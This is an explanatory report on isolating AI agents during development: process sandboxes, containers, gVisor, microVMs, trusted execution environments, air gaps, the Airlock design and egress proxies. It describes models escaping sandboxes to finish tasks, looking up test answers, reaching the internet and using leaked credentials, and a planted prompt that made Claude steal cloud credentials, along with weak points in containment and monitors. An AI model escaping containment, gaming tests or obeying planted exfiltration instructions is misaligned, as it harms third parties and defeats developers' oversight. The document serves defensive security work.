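# Isolation and Containment of AI Systems During Development

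## What is a sandbox for AI development, and what should it contain?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run programs they do not trust. AI developers also use them to run the untrusted commands that a model writes during training or testing. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop so that it can act over many steps. Its output can then delete files, install software or contact other computers. The sandbox keeps those effects within limits the developer set beforehand.

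Sandboxing is routine at the large companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions during training and testing, even for tasks as ordinary as editing a slide presentation.

### One test run

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an open-source testing program called Inspect. A toy example in its documentation, UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, has all the main parts. The model gets a question: is there a file named "bar.txt" in the current directory? The evaluator has put such a file there, so the right answer is yes. The model has no way of looking except through a tool, and the run goes like this:

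1. The model writes a tool call, which is a request that software outside it do something. Here it requests a list of the files in a directory.
2. The harness receives the request. This is the software around the model that passes on its tool calls, sets its permissions and records its actions. In this example Inspect is the harness.
3. The tool's code, which runs as part of the harness, sends a file-listing command into the sandbox.
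4. The sandbox executes the command and sends back the output or an error message.
5. The harness gives that text to the model, the model answers, and a scoring function checks the answer for the word "Yes".

A longer task repeats the middle steps many times. If a command fails for an ordinary reason, such as a missing file, the model normally gets the error and can try something else. If the connection to the sandbox breaks, Inspect marks that test item as failed.

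The sandbox in this example is a container, a group of processes with its own view of files and network. It runs on a host, meaning the underlying computer and its operating system, and shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, files and devices. *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for the testing system of METR, a non-profit evaluator, points out that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by software called a hypervisor. A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, which lets it start quickly. A trusted execution environment instead protects the code inside it from the host, because the processor stops even the host's software from reading or changing a region of memory.

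Inspect's automatically generated container has no network access. An evaluator who needs access can enable it, ideally with egress control, which restricts the outside addresses the sandbox may contact. This is usually done with an allowlist, which lists the permitted destinations and blocks all others. But these restrictions apply only inside the container. A tool's code runs in the harness, and only the work it explicitly hands over runs in the sandbox, so a web-search tool can reach the internet even when the sandbox has no connection. UK AISI warns its users about this, since it is easy to assume wrongly that provisioning a sandbox puts the whole agent inside it.

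The model also runs outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) presents this separation as a security feature, because every command inside the sandbox then starts from a harness outside it. The results must return to the harness, however, and UK AISI identifies a future risk that a sandboxed agent might use that return path to attack it. A successful attack would be an escape, meaning that code or an agent in a sandbox has reached something the sandbox was meant to keep from it.

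### Why development needs its own protection

Publicly available models have safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Developers deliberately switch some of these off for capability tests, because filters would hide part of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models ran without the filters and misuse monitoring that accompany a public release, but kept their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. OpenAI also reduces safeguards for its cybersecurity evaluations.

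The sandbox therefore has to provide protection that several defences would share in a finished product, and it has to do this when the developer knows least about the model. Anthropic accepts that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the containment works.

The systems near a sandbox also matter. A developer's computers hold source code, model weights and credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in). Anthropic ran the cybersecurity tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not the three outside organisations whose systems Claude models entered during the tests. The company concluded that a capable agent is a substantial threat even in an environment that contains nothing secret.

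Outside formal testing, developers also give agents real access because the work requires it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reported that the company's staff routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

### Where the risk comes from

The same account groups the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or because they do not understand the command they are requesting. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outside attacker may reach the agent through a file, a tool or the network. Outside attacks include prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

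Of these, misbehaviour by the model is the least familiar in ordinary computer security. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Better models may not reduce this problem, because although they make fewer blunders, they are also better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

A real incident can fit more than one of these categories. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt. The attack came from outside, but it arrived through a legitimate user, and the model did what that user asked. Such cases are a major reason to use containment, because a hard boundary works without anyone having to diagnose the cause. For example, a credential that is never placed in the sandbox cannot leak from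 it, regardless of who is at fault.

The alternative is to supervise the agent's actions as it works. The supervisor can be a person or a monitor, which is a program (often another AI model) that watches an agent's actions and can flag or block them. People supervise poorly over long stretches. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and they paid less attention as the requests piled up. But containment doesn't stop an agent from ruining whatever is inside the boundary. METR notes that its isolation levels limit an agent's reach but not its behaviour, and advises having a person review tool calls live when the risk is high.

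Accidents deserve their own category. In August 2025 UK AISI named agents accidentally damaging infrastructure as its primary current concern. Anthropic's scheme covers accidents but splits them between careless users and confused models, and defences designed against malice can miss them. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes two occasions when the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both incidents, but the second stage, which selects cases for a researcher to read, selected neither, probably because it concentrated on high-risk behaviour.

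Many of Inspect's routine settings guard against this kind of accident. Inspect cuts off command output at 10 megabytes by default, and its sample configurations limit each container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory, so a runaway command cannot crash the host.

Accidents should probably no longer come first. UK AISI was already testing whether agents could escape in 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

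### Containing an agent and guarding the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Protecting the weights is a separate task from containing an agent, although the two are often discussed together, as in Anthropic's risk report.

The weight-security programme in that report is meant to stop human attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not cover nation-states with novel methods or sophisticated insiders. A second employee must approve access to the weights. Staff log in with hardware keys, and their devices run only approved software. Limits on outgoing bandwidth make copying files of several terabytes slow and easy to notice. The report's passage on sandboxing treats the model itself as the adversary. The model's actions during training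 and evaluation run in sandboxes that are not supposed to have general access to the company's cluster.

Some of the same tools, especially network restrictions, are used both to stop thieves and to contain AI agents, but success against one is weak evidence of success against the other. A bandwidth cap slows a thief who has to move terabytes, but barely affects an agent that sends out a short password or issues one destructive command. Hardware keys keep strangers from logging in, but an agent already has whatever access its task needs. Anthropic says its own security measures do not directly target the model misbehaviour that the report analyses, though it believes they make some of it harder.

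A sandbox also doesn't protect the weights from theft. In a design like Inspect's, only the model's commands go into the sandbox, and the weights stay outside. But an agent that escapes could put the weights at risk if it can reach the machines that hold them. This may be why OpenAI announced stricter sandboxes and tighter control of access to weights together after the July incident.

### From confinement to AI containment

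Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Methods already existed to stop such a program from reading files without permission. The harder task was to stop it from sending the program's owner the data it had legitimately received. Unlike wrong answers, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence.

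Lampson required that any confined program be unable to leak data, even if some programs stopped working as a result. He then described three kinds of channel through which information could get out. The first was storage, such as a temporary file that the program's owner could read. The second was legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, whose details could encode a message. The third and most awkward kind was what he called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole machine.

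A confined program, he argued, must keep no memory from one use to the next. Inspect does something similar when it gives every test item its own sandbox and clears it away afterwards. If the program also made no calls on any other program, confinement would be complete, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even routine services of the operating system can carry information. His workable version had three parts:

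- Any program that a confined program calls must itself be confined, unless the customer trusts it.
- The customer determines everything that the program puts into legitimate and covert channels.
- The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity.

He conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also expected enforcement to be expensive, and suggested capping the amount of leakage as a cheaper option for customers who could tolerate some.

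In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy wanted a container to guarantee trustworthy test results as well as the secrecy that Lampson's customer needed. They were considering a future AI with human ability or beyond, and they started from the thesis that almost any goal leads an advanced AI towards subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Such a system might falsify its safety tests, tamper with the monitoring, hide dormant copies of itself in hardware or break into computers on the internet. They used "containment" to mean the barriers against all of this. An air gap, meaning physical disconnection, was not enough for them because it does not protect the tests, the monitors or the hardware.

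The thesis about subgoals was speculative, and Babcock and colleagues proposed treating it as an upper bound on the difficulty of containment in case it was false. Their list of behaviours has proved more accurate than the motive they gave for them. Models now interfere with their own tests, but Anthropic investigated three incidents from 2026 and found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, as the models were trying to complete the exercise.

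The writer Vernor Vinge had called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Babcock and colleagues agreed that it was no lasting solution, but defended it as a way to test and develop systems that would eventually be safe without it. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation tool they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, so they recommended layering dissimilar mechanisms rather than relying on a single product, in the hope that a flaw in one would not compromise the others.

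### Four properties of a sandbox

Building a sandbox and fitting tasks to it takes work, and the sandbox may reduce speed or realism once it runs. These drawbacks affect security as well as convenience. Babcock and colleagues worried that if a container was too awkward to use, a researcher would break something security-critical to get around one of its limitations.

Isolation strength depends on what an agent would have to defeat to escape and how much it could reach afterwards. Evaluators often group restrictions into named isolation levels and match the level to the risk of the work. METR has two levels, "standard" and "strict".

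Auditability, which is people's ability to find out what the agent did, can conflict with isolation. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, ran its agent in a virtual machine. When corporate customers asked why their security software could not inspect the virtual machine, Anthropic answered that the isolation containing the agent also blocked the software.

Automatic shutdown means the system can end a run without waiting for a person. Babcock and his co-authors called such mechanisms tripwires and worried that developers would ignore or disable any that seemed to give false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the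 task and alerts a person. METR's system has commands that stop a run gracefully or immediately, but a person has to notice the problem and type them.

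## How do the main isolation boundaries work?

A program cannot write to a disk on its own. When an agent's command saves "hello" to notes.txt, the program that carries out the command sends the kernel a request known as a system call. The kernel then finds the right folder, checks permissions and passes the data to the disk. Starting another program or opening a network connection works in much the same way. Confining a program therefore requires controlling which system calls it can make or which kernel receives them.

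Engineers usually rank isolation methods from process sandboxes, the lightest, to physically separate machines. Each method works only if certain components, called the trusted computing base, have no exploitable faults. Tracing the write to notes.txt is a simple way to find out which components these are.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the agent's programs directly on the host, where the host's own kernel enforces extra rules on them. On macOS, the built-in mechanism is Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the computer, Landlock restricts its access to files and network ports, and seccomp filters its system calls by type. Anthropic uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap for its coding agent, Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, commands can read files and can write within the project folder, but they have no network access by default.

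*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents how a developer sets up the Linux version. The developer first lists the kinds of action that a set of rules covers, such as reading, writing and deleting files, and the kernel denies these unless a rule allows them. The developer then adds the rules, each of which permits certain actions on a folder and everything beneath it. The program applies the rules to itself before it runs anything risky. After that it can add restrictions but never remove them, and every process it starts inherits them.

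When the agent's command tries to write notes.txt, the kernel checks the ordinary file permissions and then the Landlock rules. If several sets of rules apply, all of them must allow the write. If the write passes these checks, the command creates a normal file on the host's disk, which the user can open immediately. Otherwise, the command gets an error.

The host and the agent's programs share almost everything here, including the kernel, so the whole kernel belongs to the trusted computing base. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers, warns that a vulnerability in the shared kernel could allow an escape. The rules must also be correct, and the same rules can give different protection on different machines. Salaün recommends that a program check which version of Landlock the kernel offers and drop any restrictions that version does not support, so that users of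 older systems get at least some protection. The first two versions, for example, could not restrict truncating a file (cutting its contents short).

### Containers

The host's kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and network through a feature called namespaces. A related feature, control groups, caps the processor time and memory each container can use.

The system call for notes.txt still goes directly to the host's kernel, but the kernel looks for the file in the container's own tree, so the same path can refer to one file inside the container and another outside it. Data written to the file normally goes into storage that belongs to the container and is deleted with it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the main file tree is read-only and the agent can write only to temporary folders held in memory. Another option is an overlay filesystem, which keeps the agent's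 changes in a separate layer so that a person can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

An evaluator can also mount a folder from the host, in which case the agent's writes to that folder change real files on the host. UK AISI's Inspect blocks writable mounts by default, because an agent that could edit even one host folder might change the configuration of later tests. Inspect accepts read-only mounts if the versions of Docker (the most common container software) and Linux are recent enough to keep everything inside the folder read-only. These checks don't cover other ways an agent can reach the host, such as through a container that has special privileges or access to the host's devices or Docker's control channel.

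A container's trusted computing base includes the host's kernel, the software that creates the container, and the configuration. Inspect does not check that the evaluator has installed security updates for any of them. UK AISI advises against relying on the agent's lack of administrator rights inside the container, since a capable model may obtain them.

Anthropic's example of a hardened container uses about a dozen settings, including ones that remove the special powers Linux can grant to administrators, prevent programs from gaining new privileges, and allow at most 100 processes. A container without those settings provides much weaker isolation.

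### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source tool that Google developed, puts a second kernel between a container and the host's kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program without the privileges of a real one, which is why engineers describe it as running in "user space".

When the agent's command writes notes.txt, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it with its own code. It then stores the data using a more limited set of requests to the host's kernel. The command runs as if on a normal Linux system. Pure calculation needs no system calls, so it runs directly on the processor at nearly full speed, but programs that constantly open and close files can become far slower.

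gVisor still runs on the host's kernel, but the agent's code no longer interacts with that kernel directly. An attacker would normally need a fault in gVisor and then a second fault in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can reach. Using gVisor exposes much less of the host's kernel, but adds gVisor's own code to the trusted computing base.

Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in its claude.ai chat service. The containers are on Anthropic's servers, so notes.txt never touches the user's computer, and files in them last for one session. This limits both the damage an agent can do and its usefulness, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files. The main security task is to protect the servers and keep customers isolated from one another, which cloud companies have long had to do.

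### Virtual machines, small and large

Engineers call a virtual machine's own kernel the guest kernel. The processor has special features that let it run at close to normal speed while the hypervisor keeps control of memory and devices. The guest cannot use the physical disk, so software on the host imitates one. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe virtio, a standard way to connect the two sides. With virtio, the write goes through these steps:

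1. The agent's command makes a system call to the guest kernel, which checks permissions and works out where on its virtual disk the file belongs.
2. A driver in the guest kernel places the data in memory that the guest shares with the host, and adds an entry to a queue with the data's location.
3. The driver signals the software that imitates the disk.
4. That software stores the data on the host, often inside one large file that holds the entire virtual disk, and signals that it has finished.

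In a virtual machine, the agent's system calls never reach the host's kernel. Even an agent that took complete control of the guest kernel would have to get past the hypervisor and the emulated devices, which are the critical parts of the trusted computing base. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which documents the company's sandboxes for coding agents, describes giving the agent administrator rights inside its microVM. Docker grants these rights because it relies on the hypervisor rather than on any separation of privileges within the guest.

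MicroVMs reduce the amount of code that must be correct for the isolation to hold. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code, omits most of the emulated devices that a general-purpose virtual machine offers. It can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory for each. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI chose microVMs for its sandboxes after considering containers, which share the host's kernel, and gVisor, which an attacker might compromise as a first step towards the host.

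A full virtual machine works on the same principle, with a more complete set of devices. Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, with Apple's hypervisor on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. Claude Code can ask its users to approve a risky command because most are programmers. Cowork's users often can't judge such a command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The hypervisor side enforces only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms. The guest kernel enforces the other four, which would fail if the agent gained full control of the guest.

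An agent sealed off from all the user's files wouldn't be much use, so developers commonly share a folder between the host and the virtual machine. How they share it has a large effect on notes.txt. Docker offers three arrangements:

- With no shared folder, the file stays inside the virtual machine and disappears with it.
- With a direct mount, the file appears in the user's project as soon as the agent writes it. Docker acknowledges that there is then no boundary between the agent's edits and the user's files.
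- In clone mode, the agent can read the project but works on a private copy, and its changes reach the host only when the user fetches them.

With a direct mount, an agent that never leaves its virtual machine can still write a file that later runs outside it. Some files in a software project run automatically when a programmer builds the project, saves a version of it or opens it in an editor. Docker tells users to review an agent's changes as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Clone mode avoids this problem but still lets the agent read everything in the project folder, including any passwords the user keeps there.

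Cowork's shared folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. In every case, the software that serves the folder becomes part of the trusted computing base. It must work out where a path leads before checking whether the agent is allowed to use it.

### Trusted execution environments

A normal virtual machine protects the host from the guest, but the host can still read the guest's memory. Trusted execution environments prevent this. Arm, AMD and Intel have each designed a version that covers a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. In Arm's design, the host still decides how much memory the machine gets and when it runs. A small layer of trusted firmware (software built into the computer below the operating system) manages that memory so the host cannot read or change the private parts.

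The firmware can also provide evidence of what is running, a process called attestation. It computes a fingerprint of the software the machine started with, which an outside party can compare with the expected value. A match shows that the machine started correctly, but not that the software has remained uncompromised since or that an agent inside is honest.

For notes.txt, the early steps are the same as in any virtual machine. The driver then has to copy the data into memory that the guest shares with the host, because the imitation disk cannot otherwise read it. The hardware's protection ends there unless the guest encrypts the data first. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that Arm's design does not by itself stop someone from reading stored data, altering it, or replacing it with an older version.

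This protection is directed against the host, but containing an agent requires protection against the agent. Putting a hostile agent in a confidential virtual machine would hide its memory from the people supervising it. Ordinary isolation would still have to keep the agent in, and the agent and the host would share a physical processor, whose timing and use can reveal information. The protection also depends on the processor and its firmware being free of faults. Trusted execution environments are more useful for protecting the software that supervises an agent, as Airlock does.

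### Physically separate machines

An air-gapped computer has no network connection. If an agent writes notes.txt on one, the file stays on that computer's disk until a person carries it away. The agent's traffic doesn't need filtering because it has no network path out. The trusted computing base consists mostly of people and procedures. Someone has to make sure that the machine has no forgotten cable or wireless link, and that whatever comes out of it is safe to open on a connected computer. An air gap also leaves the tests unprotected, as Babcock and colleagues objected.

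UK AISI supports such tests in Inspect. The evaluator downloads the necessary tools in advance, and an optional setting makes Inspect check that every container image the test needs is already on the machine before the test starts.

The model is a bigger obstacle to air-gapping, because agents usually contact a model that runs in a data centre, and an air gap cuts that connection. The developer must therefore put a copy of the weights inside the gap and guard that copy too. For the largest models, this also means isolating a substantial cluster of machines.

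After OpenAI's models reached the internet in July 2026, several security experts thought air-gapped testing might be worth the effort, and perhaps essential for models with the strongest hacking abilities (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, announced what it called an offline world for training. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes the design in more detail. Models practise searching and browsing on a stored collection of real web pages. The code they write runs in a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, with firewalls around the physical servers. The container limits which files and processes the code can reach, and a program that escaped it would still have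 to get past the hypervisor. But the facility keeps outside connections for measurements, logs and identity checks, so "offline" describes what the models are supposed to be able to reach, and it depends on software working correctly.

### Where the control loop runs

An agent's control loop is the part of the harness that passes messages between the model and its tools. A developer can put the loop inside or outside any type of boundary.

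Inspect runs the loop outside the sandbox and sends only commands and file operations into it, as in the file-listing example. This keeps the test's instructions, records and scoring code separate from whatever the agent runs, so an agent that wrecked its sandbox still could not change the records.

A harness that runs outside the sandbox may still have more power inside it than the agent does. If the sandbox's default user is an administrator, the harness's file operations have administrator rights unless the developer specifies otherwise, so UK AISI tells developers to name the same user that the agent's tools run as. The harness also has to process whatever text comes back from the sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for workloads that run untrusted code and for software that could be compromised while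 processing a model's outputs. The harness seems to fit the second description, in which case it needs some isolation of its own.

Cowork originally ran its entire loop inside the virtual machine. Anthropic argued that this avoided a weakness of Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A cleverly worded malicious prompt, or a tired user who clicks "approve", can lead that process to run a command without them. In Cowork's original design, no component outside the virtual machine had the authority to make such an exception.

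This arrangement was unreliable. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the effect on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the agent's code can reach.

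That is correct for a file like notes.txt, because the command that writes it still runs in the virtual machine. But Anthropic separately moved local connectors, small programs that give Claude access to things like databases, out of the virtual machine, where they had been hard to audit and tended to break when it changed. They now run on the user's computer like any other installed software, and administrators decide which ones to permit. A connector that can write files does so outside the virtual machine. The safety of an outer loop therefore depends a good deal on what it can do besides sending commands into the sandbox.

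With an inner loop, an agent that takes over the virtual machine can tamper with any permission checks and logs that sit next to it. Many designs therefore put the loop inside the boundary and the enforcement outside. In Docker's microVMs, for instance, the agent runs in the virtual machine while a program on the host controls its network traffic and keeps its passwords. This protects the controls from the agent, provided the host is secure.

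### Airlock: a second virtual machine as gatekeeper

In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published Airlock, a design that does not rely on the host. It gives each agent two confidential virtual machines. The workload machine holds the agent, its control loop and its tools. The Airlock machine holds the real passwords, the logs and a supervisor that checks the agent's requests against the user's rules. The design assumes that the agent already controls the workload machine's kernel and that the host may be helping it.

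The workload machine has only two devices for exchanging data with the outside, one for files and one for network connections, and the Airlock machine operates both. The processor's firmware enforces this by letting the workload machine share memory only with the Airlock machine. Neither the agent nor the host can change that policy once it is in place. Each machine's policy identifies the other by its software's fingerprint, so a machine running different software cannot take the Airlock machine's place.

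When the agent writes notes.txt, the workload machine's kernel may first hold the data in its own memory. It later passes the data through memory the two machines share, and the firmware signals the Airlock machine without involving the host. A file server there treats the request as untrusted. It confirms that the path stays within the permitted folder, checks the user's rules, writes the data to a disk the Airlock machine controls and records the access.

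The software builds on OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source system for running agents under restrictions. OpenShell already restricts an agent's file access with Landlock and intercepts its network connections with seccomp. Those controls remain in the workload machine, but if an agent defeated them, the other machine would still enforce the same file rules, out of the agent's reach.

Under this design, enforcing the rules no longer requires trusting the host's operating system or hypervisor, but it does require trusting the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a complete Linux kernel. The prototype needed about 12,600 lines of new code, only 629 of them in the firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to prevent every hidden channel based on timing or shared hardware. The design also cannot stop an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow it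 to contact.

No processor with Arm's confidential computing features was on sale when the researchers built the Airlock prototype, so they checked that it worked on an emulator and measured its speed on an inexpensive development board that imitates the protected mode in software. The speed measurements are therefore rough estimates. They also don't test security, and the case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design.

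The main trial ran each of 12 agent tasks six times with both machines and six times with standard OpenShell in a single virtual machine. "Local time" in the table excludes time spent waiting for the model and other remote services.

| Tasks that mainly use | Total time, one machine | Total time, Airlock | Change in total | Change in local time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | −4% | +8% |
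| Memory and processor | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | +11% | +33% |
| Network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | +9% | +57% |
| All 12 tasks | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% | +33% |

Airlock slowed local work by a third, but users would hardly notice, because over 70% of the time was spent waiting for the model. The apparent speedup on disk tasks is probably due to chance, as the agent took fewer steps in those runs. Local time per step rose by 28% overall. Sending logs to an outside service, where nobody can alter them afterwards, added 4% to the total time, mainly because each new encrypted web connection had to wait about a quarter of a second until its record was safely stored.

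Tests of individual operations gave more varied results. Bulk transfers between the machines were 51–70% slower than between two programs in the same machine, while very short messages were slightly faster. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but a small write that had to be safely on the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long. Databases make many such writes, so an agent that works with one could slow down more than these tasks suggest.

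### Does the usual ranking hold?

The order from process sandboxes to separate machines reflects how much direct access hostile code has to the host's kernel. Process sandboxes and containers leave the kernel exposed, gVisor exposes a small part of it, and virtual machines put a hypervisor between the code and the kernel. This is a sensible basis for a ranking, but it covers only some of the ways an agent can do harm.

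*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate code less strongly than microVMs do. He finds microVMs harder to compare with Seatbelt, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also uses it to enforce a specific policy on what a program does. Which is safer depends on the attacks a designer wants to stop (the threat model), and he leaves the question to future research. He also distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and its host, which protects the user's computer, from the boundary between the sandbox and the network, which protects the data inside the sandbox and outsiders whom the agent might attack.

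Which boundary protects better depends on the threat. A microVM is clearly better against code that exploits a kernel flaw, because the flawed kernel is only the guest's. But an agent could also follow hidden instructions in a web page and send the user's project to a stranger. That attack needs network access rather than a kernel flaw. Claude Code's process sandbox blocks network access by default, while SideKernel blocks it only if the user turns on a setting. With default settings, the process sandbox therefore protects better against this attack, even though it is supposedly the weaker boundary.

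Neither boundary helps if the agent deletes the project by mistake, because both let the agent write to the project folder. Prasakis lists the possible destruction of everything in that folder as a risk he accepted for convenience. Docker's clone mode would save the original files because the agent works on a copy, not because of the hypervisor.

Configuration can also change the order. Anthropic's guide rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if the developer sets them up correctly. It adds that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the emulated devices. It rates its process sandbox "good" because the defaults are secure, but gives containers no fixed rating. A carelessly configured container may well provide weaker isolation than a process sandbox, even though containers usually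 rank higher.

The code around the boundary may matter more than the boundary. In Anthropic's experience across its products, the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, but a network filter that the company wrote itself failed. This isn't surprising, because the established tools have been through years of attacks by skilled people and the filter had not. Airlock's enforcement also relies on a lot of new code, which is a reason for some caution.

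A strong boundary only protects people who use it. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 ran their agents in a sandbox at the time, and 35 never had. Most of those 35 had not considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal because respondents came from his professional network, a start-up community and his university, and a third worked in security. Sandbox use among programmers in general could easily be lower. Respondents who had used sandboxes complained mostly about networking, having to set up their tools again and sharing files with the host.

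SideKernel is designed to remove these obstacles. It opens the user's current folder inside a new microVM, copies over the agent's settings and keeps login details on the host. When the agent needs a file from elsewhere, the user has to approve the request in a window outside the sandbox. Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests of convenience, such as whether installed software survives a restart. SideKernel and Docker's sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests. The tests check whether a feature exists, so they don't measure how well each sandbox would contain an agent.

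## How are network access and credentials restricted?

An agent can do harm outside a virtual machine without escaping from it. If the machine has an ordinary internet connection, a program inside can upload any file it can read or attack someone else's server. The hypervisor prevents neither, because it is designed to protect the host. Credentials give the agent further access, because a cloud service that receives a valid key will normally treat the request as coming from the key's owner, however well the developer has isolated the computer that sent it.

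Programmers' computers tend to hold many credentials. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, provisional guidance from software engineers who are trialling microVMs, mentions cloud credentials, login keys and access to infrastructure that can affect live systems. Other credentials are exposed on the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models found publicly visible, working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used them while gaining access to its servers.

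### A planted instruction to steal data

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step instructed Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 tries.

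Claude models usually resist planted instructions far better than this. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. But these defences depend on what the user appears to want, and here the user had pasted in the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. All 25 tries used the same prompt, so the rate of 24 out of 25 doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. It means an attacker who finds a working prompt can expect it to keep working.

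Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have stopped the theft. An egress control would have been enough, because it would have blocked the outgoing request no matter who had asked for it. So would a file restriction that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian government similarly advises organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards when they test its hacking skills.

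After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read the chat. They added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### From no network to a short allowlist

Most published designs begin by removing the network. In Anthropic's example of a hardened container, one setting cuts the container off from other machines, so direct connections and domain-name lookups both fail. Anthropic's microVM design has no external network interface. Claude Code's process sandbox also blocks network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced it, because the agent could work inside it largely without asking. Since users approve prompts carelessly, having fewer of them probably improves security as well as convenience.

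Few agents can do useful work with no connection, though. An agent whose control loop runs in the sandbox must at least contact its model, and coding tasks often require software packages. The usual answer is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's requests and decides which to pass on. Suppose an agent in a container with no network wants to download a package:

1. The download program sends its request to an address inside the container. A special file that the developer has shared with the container links that address to the proxy on the host.
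2. The proxy reads the name of the site and compares it with the allowlist.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens its own connection to the site and relays the data. If not, it refuses and the program gets an error.
4. The proxy logs the request in either case, if the developer has set it up to do so.

A microVM can do the same thing through a virtual connection to the host. In a cloud data centre, the developer can put the containers in a part of the network with no route to the internet and add firewall rules that block all traffic except traffic to the proxy.

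The arrangement works only if the proxy is the only way out. Many programs can be configured to use a proxy, but some ignore the setting and try to connect directly. In a container with no network, those attempts fail. Where an ordinary network connection exists, the developer has to redirect traffic at a lower level so that it reaches the proxy even if the program ignores the setting. Name lookups need restricting too. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model got online during a training run that September because the company had misconfigured the server that handled name lookups.

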